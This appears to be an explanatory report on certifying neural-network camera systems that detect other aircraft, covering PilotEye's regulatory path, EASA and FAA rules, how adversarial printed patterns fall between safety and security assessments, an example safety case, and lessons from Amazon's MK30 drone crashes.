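The severity ratings still apply to attacks because they depend on a failure's effect, not its cause. On an autonomous aircraft, a pattern that hides an intruder leads to an unannounced loss of alerts with a threat present, which is rated catastrophic. An unnoticed false detection on such an aircraft is also rated catastrophic, whether it comes from a traffic cone or from altered image data. The performance guarantees don't apply to attacks, because an attacker deliberately supplies images from outside the expected distribution.

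The simpler monitors would probably miss a small printed patch. In the earlier example, a patch 1 m wide at 700 m covered about 11 pixels, or 0.004% of a tile, so turning all those pixels from black to white would hardly change the tile's average brightness. A monitor that examined smaller areas might detect the patch, but it would also react to ordinary markings on aircraft.

### What happened to PilotEye

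Daedalean developed the traffic detector into a product called PilotEye with Avidyne, a US avionics manufacturer. Avidyne (2021) announced it at the Oshkosh air show in July 2021 as a system for general aviation and other markets. According to Daedalean's roadmap, the application for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, followed in December 2021. In April 2022, the FAA and EASA each opened a formal document of the kind regulators use to settle how an applicant should handle a feature that existing rules don't adequately cover.

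The roadmap planned certification for 2023, but PilotEye missed that date. Avidyne's founder had told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the schedule at risk. In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) reported in *Daedalean PilotEye* that the system had passed two of four certification audits and that the third was due to begin that summer. The first two audits usually cover planning and development, and the third covers verification, so the regulators had probably not finished reviewing the test evidence. AOPA added that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

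Destinus (2026), a European manufacturer of military drones and missiles, announced in January 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It said civil work would continue but the purchase would speed up military uses, and it put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of military programmes. Destinus described Daedalean's technology as "certified" but didn't name a certificate or issuing authority. As of October 2026, neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have announced an approval of PilotEye.

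## What current rules and a safety case require on changed conditions and attack

The FAA and EASA had no general rules for neural networks in aircraft, so they had to settle requirements specifically for PilotEye. Both were still working on general rules in late 2026. Their documents mainly describe the evidence a developer must produce, while numerical limits, such as ASTM's risk ratio of 0.30, come from separate standards.

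### Which documents are binding

EASA sets out its expectations in a Concept Paper on AI. Issue 2 (March 2024) is guidance, and Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) is a draft of further guidance. EASA (2026) listed both in a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, along with NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for formal specifications. EASA published this notice of proposed amendment (NPA) for comment in November 2025, and it is not binding. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal was due in 2026 to bring the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation.

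EASA wrote the first proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Those requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules that cover AI.

SAE International, a US standards body, has worked with EUROCAE since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, although EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given a target of 31 December 2026. It appears to have still been a draft in late 2026. The published standard wouldn't be law, but an applicant could use it to show compliance once a regulator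 accepted it for that purpose.

In its July 2024 plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that stay fixed in service, because those regulations already require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards. It acknowledges that its guidance on showing compliance is not adequate. The agency planned to publish position papers on specific uses in early 2026 but set no date for formal advisory circulars. In the meantime, it agrees criteria with each applicant.

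Part 108, the US rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, was also unfinished. The FAA proposed it in August 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, a White House office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026 and still had it on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

### What they ask about changed conditions

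EASA wants evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". This evidence includes robustness tests and proof that the data represents the stated conditions. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the tests covered abnormal and borderline cases, and how the developer will notice falling performance or drifting data once the system is in service.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the stated operating conditions, or operational design domain, must also guide how developers select, collect and prepare data. Developers of an aircraft detector should therefore list the background behind the intruder as one of these conditions and include enough images of sky, fields, woodland and water. The limits in the study by EASA and Daedalean did not include the background.

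The FAA requires a developer to consider the range of conditions that a fixed network will meet throughout the product's life, not only at launch. If conditions later move outside that range, the developer must address the effect through continued operational safety, which is the monitoring and correction of an aircraft design after it enters service. Each new version of the network needs its own safety assurance.

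Neither EASA's questions nor the FAA's roadmap sets a pass mark for robustness. Two developers could therefore test very different amounts of haze or snow and both claim to have followed the guidance. Whether the testing is sufficient depends largely on what the regulator accepts in each project.

How much of the European guidance applies also depends on who acts on the system's output. EASA classes systems that assist a pilot as Level 1, systems that act automatically under human oversight as Level 2, and systems that work with little or no human intervention as Level 3. NPA 2025-07 prepares for Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human may be remote or absent.

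Regulators should treat a drone that avoids aircraft automatically while a remote pilot watches over it as Level 3, even though the guidance for that level is the least settled. The pilot's supervision might qualify the drone as Level 2, but Ellis and Jennings concluded from the Canadian flights that a remote pilot wouldn't have time to decide in a fast encounter. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

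The FAA wants industry to gain experience on small drones and other low-risk applications first. It suggests that level D, the second lowest of the five design assurance levels, may be enough for small-drone systems that could lead to loss of control. That may be reasonable if the main danger is a small drone falling on open country, but the level for detect and avoid should depend on the harm to people in the other aircraft.

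### How Part 108 could change the need for a camera

Under the proposed Part 108, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, flying in Class B and C airspace (which surrounds busier airports), or flying over the most densely populated areas. The FAA may have changed these provisions since. In January 2026 it reopened the public comment period, and Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) notes that the agency particularly wanted views on right of way and detect and avoid.

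The proposal would still require drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. But the change in right of way could weaken the case for fitting cameras, which matter most for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

The danger would remain, because a glider pilot can give way only to a drone they can see. According to the visual search model that Underhill and colleagues updated, a pilot in perfectly clear air is as likely to spot a drone 400 m away as a light aeroplane 2 km away that has 25 times the drone's visible area. A safety case should include these encounters regardless of who has the legal duty to give way.

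### Safety and security assessments

Aviation assesses accidents and attacks separately. A safety assessment compares how severe a failure would be with how often it will occur, and nobody can estimate how often an attack will occur.

The security assessment under DO-326A/ED-202A, a process standard from RTCA and EUROCAE, considers how difficult an attack would be. Engineers list the points an attacker could reach, such as data links, maintenance ports and software updates. They trace how access at each point could lead to a failure identified in the safety assessment, and use the severity assigned there. They then judge the access, knowledge, equipment and time the attack would need, given the existing protection. An attack with a more severe outcome must be more difficult to carry out. If the attack is too easy, the developer adds protection and repeats the assessment.

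This process suits altered image data well. Suppose someone could install false camera software during maintenance that hides every intruder aircraft. On an autonomous aircraft, the result could be catastrophic, so the developer must make the attack very difficult. The developer could require a digital signature on each update and make the computer reject images from an unauthenticated camera.

A pattern printed on an intruder aircraft fits poorly within the scope of DO-326A, which deals with "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". That term includes malware and false data from external systems but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance. Painting a pattern on one's own aircraft doesn't give access to the ownship's electronics or change any data stored there. The camera records the scene correctly, and the error occurs in the network that processes the image.

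The adversarial pattern could go unassessed because safety and security engineers each have a reasonable argument for excluding it. A safety engineer may argue that it is deliberate and has no failure rate, and a security engineer may argue that nobody has tampered with the ownship. A developer could argue that the pattern is a kind of false data, like a forged ADS-B message, but the definition doesn't clearly settle this. The developer and regulator should agree at the start which team will assess it.

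iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard on AI security that leaves less doubt, because it covers adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make a model err. A printed pattern fits that definition even if the attacker never touches the ownship. The draft isn't specific to aviation, so it would help only if aviation regulators adopted the same definition.

The US documents cover such attacks in less detail. The FAA's roadmap sets no requirement for adversarial inputs. The proposed Part 108 would require operators to have cybersecurity programmes, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Protecting networks and accounts would not prevent an attack that uses paint on another aircraft.

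Adding attacks to the average risk ratio wouldn't close this gap either. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.20 in ordinary encounters, and a pattern defeats it every time. If one dangerous encounter in 1,000 involves the pattern, the overall ratio is

$$0.999 \times 0.20 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.2008$$

The system would stay within the 0.30 limit until attacks made up an eighth of dangerous encounters. But it would give no protection during any attack, so the safety case needs a separate claim about the pattern.

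### A safety case for a camera-based system

A safety case sets out claims of this kind and the evidence and assumptions that support them. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for arguing that a trained network is safe enough for its role. It derives requirements for the network from what the whole system must achieve. The developer then has to justify the data, training and verification, and how the network fits into the finished system. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the avoidance logic and security need separate arguments.

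No developer appears to have published a complete safety case for a camera-based detect-and-avoid system, so the example here is invented. Its top claim is that a drone has a risk ratio of no more than 0.30 against crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, on flights that begin within stated conditions. Those conditions are daylight, no rain, visibility of at least 5 km, a surveyed area of flat farmland, and closing speeds of up to 60 m/s.

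The operator can check or control most of these before take-off. Closing speed depends partly on the intruder, so the operator would have to justify the limit from local traffic records. The operator can't make "intruder above the horizon" a condition, because another pilot may approach from below. The safety claim has to include those encounters and count the missed detections.

The developer can divide the limit among the ways in which the system could fail:

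| Reason for the NMAC | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Conditions have changed and the monitor hasn't noticed | 0.05 |
| The detector doesn't produce a track in time | 0.12 |
| The manoeuvre fails despite a good track | 0.08 |
| The system's own manoeuvre causes the NMAC | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.28 |

Each allowance is a fraction of the NMACs that would occur without the system. The total leaves a margin of 0.02.

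**Data coverage.** The first subclaim is that the images represent the stated conditions. The evidence is a count of independent encounters for each combination of light, visibility, ground and aircraft type, and a check that the labels are accurate. Four kinds of light, three levels of visibility, four types of ground and five types of aircraft make 240 combinations. Thirty encounters in each would require 7,200 encounters, so most developers would need simulated images and evidence that these resemble real ones. The weakest assumption is that the list includes every condition that affects the network, since a detector may fail because of something unlisted, such as shadows in a freshly ploughed field.

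**Detector performance.** Suppose the drone needs a track at least 14 seconds before the aircraft meet, when they are 840 m apart at the highest closing speed. The subclaim is that the detector provides a track by then in at least 88% of would-be NMACs. The evidence comes from real encounters that the training team has never used. If the detector fails in no more than six of 100 independent encounters, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 12%. A detector with a true failure rate of 4% would pass this test about 89% of the time.

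The weakest assumption is that the test has the same mix of backgrounds as real operations. With miss rates of 3.4% above the horizon and 100% below it, the Canadian camera would stay within the 12% allowance only if fewer than about 9% of dangerous encounters involved an intruder below the horizon. This limit is much stricter than the 28% calculated earlier because the detector can use only part of the total allowance.

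The monitor must detect when conditions leave the stated range, and the drone must then land or leave the area in time. If 10% of would-be NMACs occur after such a change, the monitor and the response together must prevent at least half of them to stay within the 0.05 allowance. Developers can test this by flying towards low sun, light rain and thickening haze, and by counting false warnings in good conditions. The weakest assumption is that untested conditions will trigger the monitor as reliably as tested ones.

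The **avoidance logic** subclaim covers both manoeuvres that fail to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and manoeuvres that cause one. The evidence is a large simulation that includes safe encounters and uses the detector's real errors as input to the logic. Proofs like those for the ACAS sXu networks can add support if the developer includes realistic errors in range, bearing and closing speed. The weakest assumption is that errors last as long in simulation as in reality, where the detector might overestimate distance throughout the approach.

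To show that the system is secure against someone who tries to change its software or image data, a safety case would use the DO-326A assessment, controls on updates, and penetration tests. The weakest assumption in this argument is that nobody has corrupted the model or its training data before these protections apply.

The argument about printed patterns needs different evidence. A test team with access to the network's weights would design patterns up to a stated size, put them on real aircraft and measure the risk ratio. It would also fly plain panels of the same size for comparison, and include slow overtaking encounters. The weakest assumption is that an attacker won't find a better pattern than the test team did, so the claim should name the patterns and attack methods the team tested.

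### Amazon's drone accidents

Accidents involving Amazon's MK30 delivery drone can be used to test the arguments about conditions, monitoring and deployment. They are not known to have involved a camera searching for other aircraft, so they can't show how often such a camera misses an intruder.

In December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed during testing in Oregon. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that the drones' lidar sensors registered rain as the ground, which made the drones shut down their propellers more than 200 ft (61 m) up. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. A raindrop reflects the pulse sooner than the ground does, so the measured height can be far too low.

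According to DroneXL, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. Any rain tests done before the update would no longer have been good evidence. In a safety case, every component would still have been approved, but the argument linking the old test results to the new software would have failed.

The crashes also show that failures across a fleet may not be independent, because two drones with the same software can fail for the same reason in the same weather. A spare sensor would help only if rain didn't affect it in the same way.

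A plausibility check might have caught the false reading. If a lidar measures ten times a second and its height reading drops from 61 m to zero between measurements, the drone would have to be descending at 610 m/s. Software could reject such a drop, or check it against air pressure, before stopping the propellers. Checking the rate alone wouldn't be enough if the false height fell gradually. A camera-based system could check an intruder's distance in a similar way, although a pattern that slowly shrinks the detected box might evade the check.

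The October 2025 accident involved a stationary crane near Amazon's delivery site in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* says workers had raised the crane by 08:00. An MK30 hit it at 09:49. A second MK30 hit it while the crane operator, who had stopped work, was examining the damage. The collisions were nine minutes apart, according to the separate NTSB records for the first drone (NTSB, 2025) and the second (NTSB). Both drones suffered substantial damage, and a battery fire followed, but nobody was hurt.

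Investigators have not publicly attributed the collisions to a particular sensor, so blaming a camera, or lidar again, would be speculation. DroneXL suggests that either the drones' autonomous systems failed or the flight planning didn't account for the crane. Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries but planned to resume them two days after the accident, following an internal review.

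The crane had been standing for nearly two hours before the first collision. A safety argument based on a map or a site survey would have needed to show how soon Amazon would learn of a new obstacle. If the loss of the first drone had immediately closed the area to others, the second might have turned back, provided it wasn't already too close. A monthly incident review would be far too slow to trigger such a closure.

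### Changes after approval

The rain crashes show why a developer must work out what evidence a change affects before releasing it. For the camera-based system in the example, different changes would require new evidence for different subclaims:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Detector tests, monitor settings, avoidance simulations and pattern tests |
| New camera or lens | Data coverage, distance accuracy and the tests that depend on them |
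| Heavier drone | Avoidance simulations and the required warning time |
| New region or season | Data coverage, detector tests and the mix of encounters |
| New right-of-way rule | Encounter set, if pilots begin to manoeuvre differently |

A retrained network is the most demanding case because it can fail in new ways even when its average accuracy barely changes. Suppose the old version failed in 10 of 200 recorded encounters and the new one fails in 8, all of which the old version handled correctly. The update has then fixed 10 failures and introduced 8. The developer should investigate the new failures before release, especially if they share a background or type of aircraft.

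If rain affects 2% of flights, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen test flights will include no rain. After a sensor's software changes, developers should therefore deliberately test the sensor in rain, glare, dust and other conditions that could alter its readings.

The FAA doesn't specify how much testing a small revision needs, only that the method should be proportionate. In the Oregon crashes, a software update to an existing sensor caused two drones to stop their propellers in flight. Developers should therefore decide how much to retest based on what the changed component can make the aircraft do, even if little of its code has changed.
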